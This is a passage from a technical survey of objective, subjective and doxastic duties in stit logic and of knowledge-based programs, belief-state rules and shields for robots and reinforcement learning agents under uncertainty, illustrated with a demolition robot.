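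They keep Horty's original duty as the objective one and add a subjective duty, ⊙ₛ. A choice L′ is subjectively at least as good as L if, at every moment the agent leaves open, the counterpart of L′ is at least as good as the counterpart of L, whatever the other agents do. The new rule is

⊙ₛφ holds for α if and only if every subjectively optimal choice of α, and every counterpart of it, guarantees φ.

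In the bet where declining pays 10, betting on heads pays 10 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, betting on tails pays the reverse, and declining pays 10 either way. With Horty's types, declining is never worse than either bet and is better than each in one situation, so it is the only optimal type, and Nikolai has an epistemic duty to decline. Without types, one starts from a particular choice, such as declining when the coin shows heads, and finds its counterpart, declining when the coin shows tails. The payoffs compared are the same, so declining is the only subjectively optimal choice. Nikolai therefore subjectively ought to decline, and he knows that he ought to.

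When declining pays 5, no act dominates any other, and Nikolai has no duty to bet or to decline. When declining pays nothing, both bets dominate it, so he ought to bet, but he has no duty to win because each bet loses in one of the situations. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) wrongly counted declining as optimal here, and Ramírez Abarca's later book-length treatment corrects the error.

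Ramírez Abarca explains why the two approaches agree by proving that any of Horty's models with finitely many choices can be turned into a model without types in which the corresponding statements are true. In the new model, two situations are indistinguishable only if the agent cannot tell their moments apart and performs the same type of act in both. But for the proof he has to weaken his own ranking by dropping the comparison for each thing the other agents might do.

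Ramírez Abarca's ranking and Horty's ranking of types sometimes give different results. Suppose Nikolai and Dolokhov each put down a kopeck at the same time. If Dolokhov plays heads, Nikolai earns 10 roubles with heads and 9 with tails. If Dolokhov plays tails, Nikolai earns 5 with heads and 4 with tails. Heads is better by one rouble whatever Dolokhov does, so on Ramírez Abarca's ranking Nikolai ought to play it. On Horty's ranking, heads does not dominate tails, because the worst result of heads, 5, is lower than the best result of tails, 9. Pacuit and colleagues warned against this error in their exercise example.

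Ramírez Abarca's version also has a complete set of axioms for the subjective duty, which means the axioms are enough to prove every statement true in all its models. In 2023 nobody knew whether Horty's logic of epistemic duties could have a complete set.

### Adding probabilities

The miners case has the same structure as the first bet, with 9 for declining instead of 5. Blocking A gives (10, 0), blocking B gives (0, 10) and blocking neither gives (9, 9). No act dominates another, so the team has no subjective duty to block a shaft or to leave both open. This conflicts with the judgement that made the case interesting, which was that the team ought to leave both open. Dominance does not depend on the size of a gain or loss. Blocking A counts as optimal because it might save one more miner than blocking neither, even though it might save nine fewer.

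Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a duty that does take account of size. They call it doxastic, which means "concerning belief". The agent assigns probabilities to the histories, and the expected utility of a choice L is

EU(L) = Σ Pr(h | what α knows in choosing L) × Value(h)

where the sum covers the histories in L and in its counterparts. The agent doxastically ought to see to it that φ if every choice with the highest expected utility, together with its counterparts, guarantees φ.

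If p is the team's probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p), and blocking neither saves 9. At even odds the figures are 5, 5 and 9, so the team ought to block neither shaft. If p is above 0.9, it ought to block A, even though all ten miners will die if they are in B.

| Case | Objective duty | Subjective duty | Doxastic duty at even odds |
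|---|---|---|---|
| Declining pays 5 | Bet on the correct side | None | None, since every act averages 5 |
| Declining pays 10 | Avoid the wrong bet | Decline | Decline |
| Declining pays nothing | Bet on the correct side | Bet on either side | Bet on either side |
| Miners | Block the miners' shaft | None | Block neither shaft |

Probabilities also give the demolition robot a reason to look. Suppose its designer counts harm to people in the value of each history, and "look, then demolish only if the room is empty" is a single choice. Demolishing at once is worth 10 if the room is empty and −90 if it is occupied, leaving is worth 0 in both cases, and looking first is worth 9 if the room is empty and −1 if it is occupied. The robot has no objective duty to look, and it has no subjective duty to look either, because no option dominates another. But at a 0.1 chance of occupancy, demolishing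 at once and leaving both average 0, while looking first averages 8, so the robot doxastically ought to look. If it put the chance at 0.01, demolishing at once would average 9 and looking first 8.9, so it ought to demolish without looking.

In 2001, Horty considered basing duties on expected value but decided against it because information about probabilities is often unavailable or meaningless. Ramírez Abarca replies that the probabilities can be the agent's own degrees of belief. These are easier to obtain, but using them makes the robot's duty to look depend on how confident it already is.

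### Which duty the agent broke

Suppose the rescuers leave both shafts open and one miner dies. They have kept their doxastic duty but broken their objective one. They knew they were breaking the objective duty, because the best act was to block whichever shaft the miners were in. Their excuse is that they did not know which shaft that was, so they did not know how to comply.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen write that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused if they don't know how. In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, a doctor who doesn't know what is best has no duty to begin with. If the duty is objective, a doctor who doesn't fulfill it has still failed, and whether to excuse the failure is a separate question.

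An agent who breaks a subjective duty cannot offer the same excuse. Two of the axioms rule it out:

⊙ₛφ → ◇Kφ

⊙ₛφ → K□⊙ₛφ

The first means that if the agent subjectively ought to see to it that φ, it could have done so knowingly. (In these models, knowing φ amounts to knowingly seeing to it that φ.) The second means that the agent also knows it has this duty, whatever anyone now chooses (□ means "it is settled that"). If Nikolai gets 10 for declining but bets anyway and guesses correctly, he has fulfilled his objective duty but violated his subjective one, because he took a pointless risk and could have known it.

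Objective and subjective duties can differ in this way, but they never require opposite acts. An act that is subjectively better than another is at least as good in the actual situation, because the actual situation is among those the agent leaves open. Objective and doxastic duties, however, can conflict. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate this with a case based on the film *The Verdict* (1982). An anaesthetist reads on a patient's chart that the patient has not eaten recently. In fact, the patient had a full meal an hour before admission, and the anaesthetic is fatal.

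The authors assign a value of 1 to a successful anaesthetic, 0 to withholding it and −1 to the patient's death. They set the probability that the patient has fasted at 0.9. Giving the anaesthetic then has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for withholding it. The anaesthetist objectively ought to withhold it and doxastically ought to give it. She has no subjective duty, because giving it is better if the patient has fasted and withholding it is better if not. If she gives the anaesthetic, she breaks only her objective duty, which the authors consider a good reason to excuse her.

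This excuse depends on treating a death as only as bad as a successful anaesthetic is good, which seems implausible. If a death counted more than nine times as much, she would have a doxastic duty to withhold the drug, given the same probabilities, and she would have broken that duty as well. The model also leaves out the option of asking when the patient last ate, though one would expect someone who saw a one in ten chance of killing a patient to ask.

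*Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* argues that expected utility is irrelevant to discovering what we ought to do in one-off decisions under risk or ignorance, and that in cases like the miners' we cannot know what we ought to do. It also rejects the philosopher Peter Graham's suggestion that the contradiction is only apparent and arises because people confuse acting rightly with being free of blame. This position avoids giving "ought" several senses, but the rescuers still need some standard for choosing before the water arrives, and a court or an employer needs one for judging them afterwards.

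Expected utility provides a standard for choosing when an agent cannot tell which act is best, but it takes the agent's beliefs as given. An anaesthetist who got a probability of 0.9 from a carefully kept chart and one who made it up have the same doxastic duty, meaning the duty that depends on what they believe, and both fulfil it by giving the drug.

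## Programs whose tests ask what the agent knows

The logics in the last two sections work out what an agent ought to do, but a robot also needs instructions. An ordinary program tests things that the machine can read directly from its memory, such as whether a message has arrived. In a knowledge-based program, the tests ask what the agent knows:

if K p then do a

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) sets out the theory of such programs, which computer scientists first developed for networks of computers. Each computer in a network can read only its own memory and the messages that reach it, so it has the same difficulty as a robot outside a closed door.

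Suppose a sender has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. An ordinary program for the sender is "keep sending until an acknowledgement arrives". The knowledge-based version is "keep sending until you know that the receiver has the bit". In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses compare the two on a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. The acknowledgement comes back after ten rounds, so the ordinary program sends the bit ten times. The knowledge-based program sends it five times, because by then the sender knows that its first message has arrived. The designer did not have to specify how the sender would learn this, so the same program also works on a line where the sender can learn it only from an acknowledgement.

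### Why such a program does not run as written

Whether a machine knows something depends on which runs, or complete courses of events, fit its local state, the information it has at that moment. The machine therefore can't look up whether it knows something in its memory, as it can an acknowledgement. Which runs are possible depends partly on what the machine does, which in turn depends on the results of its knowledge tests.

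Fagin and colleagues deal with this circularity by treating a knowledge-based program as a specification. All the runs that an ordinary program could produce together determine what the agent knows at each point. The ordinary program implements the knowledge-based program if, given that knowledge, it does exactly what the knowledge-based program prescribes. A knowledge-based program can have one implementation, several or none.

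Halpern and Moses give an example of a rule that no ordinary program can satisfy. On the line that always delivers, sending the bit even five times seems wasteful, so a designer might write "stop sending once you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit". If an ordinary program has the sender send the bit at the start, the sender already knows that the bit will arrive, because it knows its own program. Under this rule, it should therefore not send the bit. But if the program never sends the bit, the bit will never arrive, so the sender should send it. The faulty rule appeared in a draft of the book by Fagin and colleagues, who took several months to notice the problem. "Report the gas leak unless you know that somebody will report it" has the same flaw when only one person is in a position to report it.

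Halpern and Moses repair the rule by changing the test so that the sender stops once it believes the bit would arrive even if the sender sent nothing more. Evaluating this test means considering runs in which the sender departs from its own program. With the new test, the sender on the reliable line sends the bit once.

A program can also have two implementations. Fagin and colleagues describe a robot on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its surroundings push it forward, at most one position at a time, and its only action is to halt for good. It should halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor can be off by one in either direction, and it remembers only the current reading. Its program is "if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt".

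A reading of 3 is always enough for the robot to know that it is in the region, because it must then be at 2, 3 or 4. Whether a reading of 4 is enough depends on which readings make the robot halt. If it halts only on 3, it can reach position 5 and read 4 there, so it can't know from a reading of 4 that it is in the region. Halting only on 3 is therefore an implementation. If the robot instead halts on 3, 4 or 5, it can never get past position 4, because every reading it could get there makes it halt. It must then be at 3 or 4 when it reads 4, and at 4 when it reads 5. In both cases it knows that it is in the region, so this is an implementation too. Neither implementation ever halts the robot outside the region, but a robot that halts only on 3 may cross the whole region without getting that reading, and never stop.

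According to Fagin and colleagues, such a program has exactly one implementation in reasonable settings if the agents always know what time it is and the tests don't refer to the future. The runs can then be built round by round, because what has happened so far determines what each agent knows now, and therefore what it does next. The faulty rule for the sender refers to the future, and the robot on the track has no clock. If the robot had a clock and got a reading of 4 at time 3, it would know that it was at position 3, since it could not have gone any further. Halting only on 3 would then no longer be correct, but halting on 3, 4 or 5 would be.

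### Why a robot that never errs must know

Even if the demolition robot's designer leaves out K and requires only that the robot never demolish an occupied room, the robot still has to know that a room is unoccupied when it demolishes it. Moses (2016) proves this in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. By his Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, if p has to be true whenever an agent does a, then the agent has to know p whenever it does a.

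His example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but one day the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, so it refuses to pay her. The bank's rule mentions only the state of her account, but if the machine paid customers without knowing their balances, it could eventually pay someone who had no money.

If a robot never demolishes an occupied room in any possible run, then it demolishes a room only when it knows the room is empty. Suppose it demolishes a room without knowing this. By the definition of K, there is a possible situation in which the robot has the same local state but the room is occupied. The robot acts on its local state alone, so it demolishes the room in that situation too, which contradicts the assumption.

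The converse also holds, because whatever an agent knows is true. A program therefore follows the world-state rule in every possible run if and only if it follows the knowledge-conditioned permission in every possible run. The two rules can differ on a single occasion. A robot that demolishes a room without checking breaks the knowledge-conditioned permission, but it doesn't break the world-state rule if the room happens to be empty. Following the knowledge-triggered prohibition, which forbids demolition only if the robot knows that somebody is inside, does not guarantee that a program follows the world-state rule.

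The proof assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it does a, and that p holds whenever the agent does a. Moses calls an action that meets the first condition "conscious", even when the agent is a very simple machine. He notes that the theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems, in which agents cannot count on acting at every step. He adds that some variants do, and that others cover programs that leave some choices open.

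Knowledge in this sense doesn't require a sensor or reflection. In Moses's example, when a bedside lamp's switch is off, the switch can be said to know that the lamp is not lit. If in every possible run a guard clears every room before unlocking the robot, the robot knows that the room is empty as soon as the guard unlocks it. If the guard sometimes forgets, the robot doesn't know that the room is empty, even on days when the guard remembers.

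To avoid ever paying out by mistake, the cash machine has to turn away customers like Alice. A designer might want to rule out that kind of mistake too, so that the robot never leaves an empty room standing. By the same proof, the robot would then have to know that a room was occupied whenever it spared one, so it would always need to know which rooms were occupied and which were empty.

### When a small risk is acceptable

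Most designers have to accept some risk. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) ask what an agent has to believe if p only needs to be true with high probability when the agent acts. Their opening example shows that the agent doesn't have to be highly confident of p every time it acts.

Alice and Bob are supposed to fire together. When Alice fires, the probability that Bob fires too should be at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which the line loses with probability 0.1. Bob fires if he receives at least one, and he sends a message back telling Alice whether he will fire. The line loses this message with probability 0.1 too. Alice fires regardless of what she hears. The probability that Bob fires with her is 0.99, so they meet the requirement. But with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, Bob receives neither message and Alice receives his reply that he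 won't fire. She then fires even though she is certain that he will not.

The requirement does fix Alice's average belief. Zamir and Moses prove that the agent's expected degree of belief in p when it acts equals the probability that p is true when it acts. Alice hears "yes" with probability 0.891 and is then certain that Bob will fire. With probability 0.1 she hears nothing and believes to degree 0.99 that he will, and with probability 0.009 she hears "no" and believes it to degree 0. The average is 0.891 + 0.099 + 0 = 0.99. The theorem assumes that, given the agent's information, the truth of p is independent of whether the agent acts. This assumption can fail if the agent chooses its actions at random.

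It follows that if p is true with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases in which it acts, it believes p to degree 1 − ε or more. Suppose the demolition robot's designer requires 99 percent of demolished rooms to be empty, so that ε is 0.1. The robot must then be at least 90 percent confident in at least 90 percent of its demolitions. The requirement sets no minimum share of demolitions in which its confidence must reach 99 percent. The robot could even meet the requirement while knowingly killing someone, because in a few cases it could demolish a room that it knew was occupied. To rule this out, the designer has to set a condition on each decision.

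### Knowledge states

*Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) uses knowledge-based programs to guide a single agent towards a goal. At each moment the agent has a knowledge state, the set of world states it considers possible. This is the belief support of a POMDP agent. The agent calculates its knowledge state step by step from what it has done and observed, which avoids the circularity that kept the general programs from running.

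Progression is the calculation of the agent's knowledge state after an action, and it differs for physical and sensing actions. A physical action changes the world but gives the agent no new observation, so the new knowledge state contains every state that the action could produce from any of the old ones. A sensing action returns feedback without changing the world, and the agent removes the states in which that feedback is false. Real actions often do both, but Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, point out that any such action can be split into a physical part and a sensing part.

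In Lang and Zanuttini's main example, a machine has three components. The agent knows that component 1 works exactly when 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of 2 and 3 is broken. Its program goes through the components in order, testing each one if the agent doesn't know whether it works and repairing it if the agent knows it is broken. Component 1 is broken in all three possible starting states, so the agent repairs it without testing it. The agent doesn't know whether component 2 works, so it tests that one. If component 2 works, the only state left is one in which component 3 is broken, so the agent repairs component 3 without testing it.

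An ordinary policy in Lang and Zanuttini's sense can branch only on the feedback it has just received. Here it would have to be "repair 1, test 2, and if 2 works, repair 3", with another branch for the case where 2 is broken. That policy suits only an agent that starts with this particular knowledge, but the knowledge-based program also works for agents that start with other knowledge.

### The demolition robot's program

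The demolition robot can follow a rule that many people would consider sensible, which is to look first, demolish only if it knows the room is empty, and otherwise ask its operator:

    if ¬K occ ∧ ¬K¬occ then look
    if K¬occ then demolish else ask

Suppose that when the robot looks, it sees that the room is empty, sees that it is occupied, or sees only dust. It could see only dust whether the room is empty or occupied, so that result rules out neither.

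| | Robot sees an empty room | Robot sees people | Robot sees dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state at the start | {occupied, empty} | {occupied, empty} | {occupied, empty} |
| Knowledge state after looking | {empty} | {occupied} | {occupied, empty} |
| Is K¬occ true? | Yes | No | No |
| Next action | Demolish | Ask | Ask |

Lang and Zanuttini call a program a valid plan if it always stops in a knowledge state that satisfies the goal. Goals concern only the final state, so a goal can include a rule about earlier conduct only if the state records that conduct. One can add a variable, harm, that becomes true if the robot demolishes an occupied room. The goal is then for the robot to know that harm is false and that it has either demolished the room or asked. The program above reaches this goal in all three columns.

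Suppose the designer replaces the second line with the knowledge-triggered version, "if K occ then ask else demolish". If the robot sees dust, it now demolishes the room. In one of the two states it then considers possible, it has killed someone, so it does not know that harm is false. The program is not a valid plan, even if the room was in fact empty.

A program containing only "ask" is also valid, because a robot that always asks never harms anybody. The goal therefore doesn't require the robot to look, and it looks only because the designer wrote that line. In the logics of obligation, a duty to look had to follow from how good or bad the outcomes were, but a programmer can put the look before the test without deciding when an agent is morally obliged to inquire.

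The instruction to ask the operator also matters, because a program that acts only on what it knows can get stuck. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) gives a program for the computer game Minesweeper that repeatedly clicks on any square it knows to be free of mines. It never sets off a mine, but on some boards it reaches a point where the clues don't show which of the remaining squares are safe. A human player would then guess, but this program would loop forever without clicking. The demolition robot can ask its operator instead. If the operator's answers are reliable, the designer can treat asking as another sensing action and have the robot repeat the test afterwards.

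### How hard it is to run, check and find such programs

Anyone can turn a valid knowledge-based program into an ordinary policy by working out in advance what the agent would know in every case, but the policy can be much larger than the program. A test such as "you know the values of an even number of these variables" takes one line but covers an enormous number of knowledge states. Lang and Zanuttini prove that some problems have short knowledge-based programs but no short ordinary policy. For programs without loops, their proof relies on a standard assumption of complexity theory.

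The result for programs with loops needs no such assumption. One such program has a length that grows only polynomially with a number n, but it takes about 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps to finish. An ordinary policy of similar length has too few distinct configurations to run for that long and then stop, because it would repeat itself for ever if it came back to the same line with the same values in memory. *Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs* (2020) extends the approach to several agents and again finds programs shorter than any reactive equivalent.

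A short program requires more calculation while the agent is acting, because the agent has to work out what follows from what it has seen. Zanuttini and colleagues show that one step can require several calls to a satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The number of calls grows only logarithmically, and they consider this reasonable for many applications because solvers have become very efficient. They also argue that people can read these programs more easily than ordinary policies, which helps when someone has to justify a machine's decision after a failure, for instance in court. For example, the rule "Demolish only if you know the room is empty" is easier to defend or criticise than a long table of sensor readings.

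Checking a program before using it can be much harder than running it. The table gives Lang and Zanuttini's results, including some from their earlier work.

| Task | With loops | Without loops |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a given program is valid | EXPSPACE-complete | In Π₂ᵖ |
| Find a valid program of limited size | EXPSPACE-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Find a valid program of any size | 2-EXPTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

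The classes Π₂ᵖ and Σ₃ᵖ are a little above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. EXPSPACE allows memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and 2-EXPTIME allows a running time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means the task is as hard as anything in its class. These are worst cases, but a person can check the demolition robot's program by reading three columns of a table. Designers still have good reason to keep safety rules short and free of loops, because the worst cases are so hard.

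If the agent can only sense, the difficulty of deciding whether a loop-free plan exists depends on whether its goal includes staying ignorant of something. If the goal is only to know things, extra observations can never spoil a plan, and the problem is coNP-complete. If the agent must also avoid learning something, it has to choose its observations carefully, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which complexity theorists believe is harder. Lang and Zanuttini explain that a robot might want not to know something because others may be watching, as when someone whose laptop is connected to a projector avoids opening an email in front of an audience.

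All these programs inherit a limitation of K, which makes no allowance for error. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of a robot whose sensor measures the distance to the nearest wall as 3.1 metres. The reading should make the robot more confident of that distance but does not guarantee it. A knowledge state cannot record the added confidence, so a demolition robot with only its microphone would always end up asking. Lang and Zanuttini, in *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs*, therefore allow tests such as "if the probability of φ is larger than p".

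## Rules on probability and shields for agents that see only part of the state

A program that tests whether a probability exceeds p needs a value for p, but people giving instructions tend to say "high" or "fairly sure". *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, the final version of Bramblett and Srivastava's 2024 paper, has the planner choose the thresholds in rules that the user writes.

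### Rules with adjustable thresholds

A belief-state query compares the probability of a statement φ, according to the belief state b, with a threshold Θ:

Pr[φ]_b > Θ

Any other comparison can replace ">". A second kind of query concerns things the agent can see directly, such as whether it has passed a certain point. Users join queries with "and" or "or" and attach an action to each combination, which gives a list of if-then-else rules covering every possible belief state. For the robot that has lost contact with its spaceship, the list is

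    if Pr(robot broken) > Θ₁ then repair robot
    else if Pr(ship broken) > Θ₂ then repair ship
    else wait

The robot comes first because any repair can introduce new faults, which the user would rather risk in the robot than in the ship. The goal is to reach the repair station of whichever is really broken, and every step before that costs 1. The planner looks for the values of Θ₁ and Θ₂ that minimise the expected cost. The robot follows the user's list whatever values the planner picks.

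A threshold can take infinitely many values, but most differences between them don't change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the demolition robot can listen through its microphone at most twice. It starts with a 0.1 probability that someone is inside, and after listening, that probability can only be 0.003, 0.02, 0.1, 0.39 or 0.78. Thresholds of 0.15 and 0.35 therefore lead to the same behaviour, because none of the probabilities it can reach lies between them.

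Bramblett and Srivastava prove that this holds for any such list of rules if the agent has a fixed deadline. The deadline leaves only finitely many possible sequences of actions and observations. The paper calls the set of sequences that are possible under a given choice of thresholds the braid of that choice. Choices with the same braid have the same expected cost, and they form blocks of neighbouring values. The expected cost is therefore piecewise constant, which means it is the same throughout each block and can change only at the edges.

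However, the cost is not convex, so a planner that keeps moving towards lower-cost thresholds can get stuck. Bramblett and Srivastava estimated the cost of 251,001 pairs of thresholds for a version of the spaceship problem with a deadline of 12 steps and both repair stations five steps away. They found two separate regions of low cost. In one, Θ₁ is 0.16 or less, so the robot counts even a 17 percent chance that it is broken as "high". Bramblett and Srivastava explain that with so little time, the best strategy is to pick a station and go there whatever the sensors report. A user who said "high" probably didn't mean 17 percent. The method guarantees that the robot applies the user's rules in the user's order, but the planner decides what "high" means. A user who cares about the number can restrict the planner's search, for example to values above 0.9.

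Their algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, begins with the whole permitted range as a single block. It picks a block, draws thresholds from it at random and simulates one run. It then splits the block into the thresholds that would have allowed the same run and those that would not. It tracks the average cost in each block and returns the block with the lowest average cost when time runs out. The probability that it finds the best block approaches one as the number of simulated runs grows. The number of different costs can grow exponentially with the deadline, but finding the best policy without restrictions is also hard. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on giving belief states to language models, notes that this problem is PSPACE-hard with a fixed deadline and undecidable without one.

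Bramblett and Srivastava tested the algorithm on four problems. In the spaceship problem, its policies had a 15.68 percent lower expected cost than policies with random thresholds. In the other three, random thresholds more than tripled the cost. They also ran DESPOT, a planner that did not have the user's rules. Its expected cost was 20.0 percent lower on a variation of the spaceship problem and 13.3 percent lower on a variation of a problem about visiting shops. But its behaviour fitted the user's rules in only 7.3 percent of the spaceship runs and none of the shop runs, even though a run counted as compliant if any thresholds could have produced it.

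The rule for the shop problem begins, "If you are significantly unsure of your current location, scan the area." A belief-state rule can therefore require an agent to gather information. But here too the planner sets the threshold for "significantly unsure", and because every step is penalized, it is pushed towards a threshold that makes the robot scan only as often as it needs to.

### Shields on the belief support

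A planner can rule out forbidden actions before the agent acts, but a reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may discover that an action is disastrous only by taking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield to prevent this. The shield is a component that identifies the safe actions and lets the agent choose only among them.

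The shield uses the belief support, the set of states that the agent has not ruled out. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give the rule for updating it. If B is the old support, a the action and z the observation, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : Pr(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and Pr(z | s′) > 0}

In words, the agent keeps each state that it could have reached from one of the old states and in which it could have observed z. The formula depends only on which probabilities are above zero, so a designer can build a shield by knowing what can happen, without knowing how often.

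In one of the test problems, an agent crosses a grid with traps. It doesn't know where it started, a move sometimes takes it two squares instead of one, and it sees only whether its current square is ordinary, a trap or the exit. Suppose the agent could be on square 1 or square 2 of a row, and there is a trap on square 4. If it moves right, it could land on square 2, 3 or 4, so the shield blocks the move, even if the agent is really on square 1 and could not have reached the trap. If the trap is on square 5 instead, the move can't reach it, but the shield still blocks the move if the agent could then no longer be sure of avoiding a trap later.

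The shield therefore permits an action only if it is safe in every state of the belief support, which means that the agent knows it is safe. This is a knowledge-conditioned permission. The size of a probability doesn't matter, so the shield blocks an action with a one in a million chance of disaster just as it blocks one with even odds. In another test problem, the agent has to escape from a faster robot and can use a turn to scan the whole grid. A scan rules out states, so the shield may then permit moves it had blocked.

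The main difficulty is computing the shield, because a problem with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports. A grid of 100 squares has about 10³⁰. The 2025 method splits the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the neighbouring squares the agent could enter from it, so that its shield can block a move into a trap across the border. When the agent doesn't know which part it is in, it may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent still never enters a forbidden state, provided the parts together cover every state and every possible starting point.

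On a grid problem with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. The 2025 paper also claims that the method handles problems two orders of magnitude larger than before, but its table shows a smaller gain. Where the authors could count the states, the largest problem the new method solved had 1.6 to 5.1 times as many states as the largest the old one solved. In one further case, the full problem had too many states to count.

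Agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while shielded agents had none in either period. After learning, shielded agents succeeded at their tasks in 95 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent for unshielded agents. During learning, agents with the divided shield succeeded in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield.

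Carr, Junges and colleagues found that agents trained with a shield remained safe without it, so a designer could eventually switch off a shield that was too cautious. The 2025 paper warns that, without a shield, an agent that keeps exploring after training may still violate the safety rule, and an agent whose reward and safety rule diverge may accept a small risk to avoid a long detour.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

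A designer who can't accept a shield's caution can set a limit on probability instead. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write such limits in a temporal logic, which has symbols for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The statements in their logic are about the agent's belief state, so a rule can specify how the agent's probabilities must develop over time. In their example, the probability of ending up permanently in an unsafe set of states has to be below 0.1, and the probability of ending up permanently in a goal set has to be above 0.8. (The formula as printed joins the two conditions with "or". That would allow an agent to have a 0.15 probability of being in the unsafe set as long as it had a 0.85 probability of being in the goal set.)

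Wang and colleagues summarise the constraint by saying that we should not take an action if we "believe" it will violate the constraint. To enforce this, they combine the belief state with an automaton, a simple machine that records how much of the rule the agent has satisfied so far. The agent then maximises its reward subject to a condition on the combined state.

A probability limit allows more actions than a shield but needs more information. Under a limit of 0.05, the demolition robot can start work after one silent reading from its microphone, which a shield would never allow. But the designer has to know how often the microphone is wrong, while a shield requires only a list of what is possible.

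A limit on the risk of each demolition still lets the total risk grow with the number of demolitions. Under a limit of 0.05, a robot that demolishes twenty rooms, each with a 0.05 chance of being occupied, has a 64 percent chance of demolishing at least one occupied room. A designer who wants to limit the risk over the robot's whole working life has to state that limit separately.

### Training a network to wait until it knows

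Planners that track a belief state can follow such rules by construction, but they are hard to run on a real robot, which would have to keep estimating probabilities from camera images and replanning. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) run the planner only in a simulator and train a neural network to imitate it.

The paper's motivating example is a household robot that helps its user leave the house in the morning. The rule is that before the user leaves, the robot should be confident that nothing needed for the day is missing. The robot searches the house, finds the user and asks about the day. When it learns that the user is going for a drive in the rain, it fetches the car keys and an umbrella. The paper argues that rewarding good outcomes might not produce this behaviour. A robot trained by reinforcement learning could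 skip finding the user and asking if something else it sees predicts when the user needs an umbrella.

Christoffersen and colleagues made two changes to an earlier method for imitating planners. First, they average the prediction error separately over the moments when the planner switches tasks, and add this to the ordinary average. Without this, a network could score well by always predicting that the planner will continue its current task, since it does so at most moments. Second, they let the network learn from its own successful runs. If the network completes a task in at most 1.1 times as many steps as the planner, they add its run to the training data. Otherwise they add the planner's run.

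Scavenger is a simulated scavenger hunt used to test the method. A robot starts in a random floor plan of three to six rooms, with a circle, a square and a triangle marked on the floor. A visual or verbal hint, hidden in one of several places, identifies the correct marker. The robot has to find the hint, go to that marker and make a single guess. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses the wrong marker or guesses before finding the hint. The last condition is the belief-state rule, since it makes even a correct guess a failure if the robot hasn't found the hint.

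The trained network succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, whether the hint was a picture or a sentence. Agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, even though they had at least 50 percent more simulator steps and frequent rewards for making progress. One of these agents found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. The gap is very large, but each method had only one training run, and the comparison covered only two versions of a single reinforcement learning algorithm. The result leaves open whether some other reward could teach the rule.

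The network then faced situations it had not seen in training, with 50 attempts at each.

| Situation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New commands, worded like those in training | Almost unchanged |
| Deliberately vague commands, such as "looks like a capital A without the crossbar" | Above 60% |
| 8 rooms | 80% |
| 12 rooms | 50% |
| 18 rooms | 36% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate "greater than 75%" for floor plans with more rooms than in training, but only the eight-room plans reached it. The success rates in the table also combine different kinds of failure, such as hitting a wall in an 18-room house, which breaks a physical rule, and guessing without the hint, which breaks the rule about knowledge.

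The paper also proves that, in certain searches, a robot using a belief-space planner always learns what it needs to know. The proof assumes that the target doesn't move and that the robot's sensors never miss it or detect it where it isn't. Each new plan must also cover places that the robot hasn't ruled out and whose combined initial probability is at least some fixed δ. Every failed plan then eliminates at least δ of the initial probability, so the robot becomes certain within roughly 1/δ plans. In Scavenger, δ is 1/6, and the robot needs at most seven plans.

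The robot must also be able to continue its search from wherever it ends up. If a door locks behind it, it may never be able to check the remaining rooms. The demolition robot's microphone violates the assumption about sensors. The theorem also covers only the planner, and Christoffersen and colleagues leave a formal guarantee for the trained network to future work.

### Keeping the rule with a false belief

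All these methods check the agent's beliefs, so an agent with false beliefs can pass the check and still do harm. Suppose the demolition robot's designer sets a threshold of 0.05 and assumes the microphone is right 85 percent of the time. After a silent reading, the robot puts the probability that someone is inside at 0.02 and starts work. But if the walls are thick and the microphone picks up only 30 percent of the people who are there, the correct probability after silence is about 0.08. The robot has followed its rule as far as it can tell, but the real risk is more than four times its estimate and above the designer's limit.

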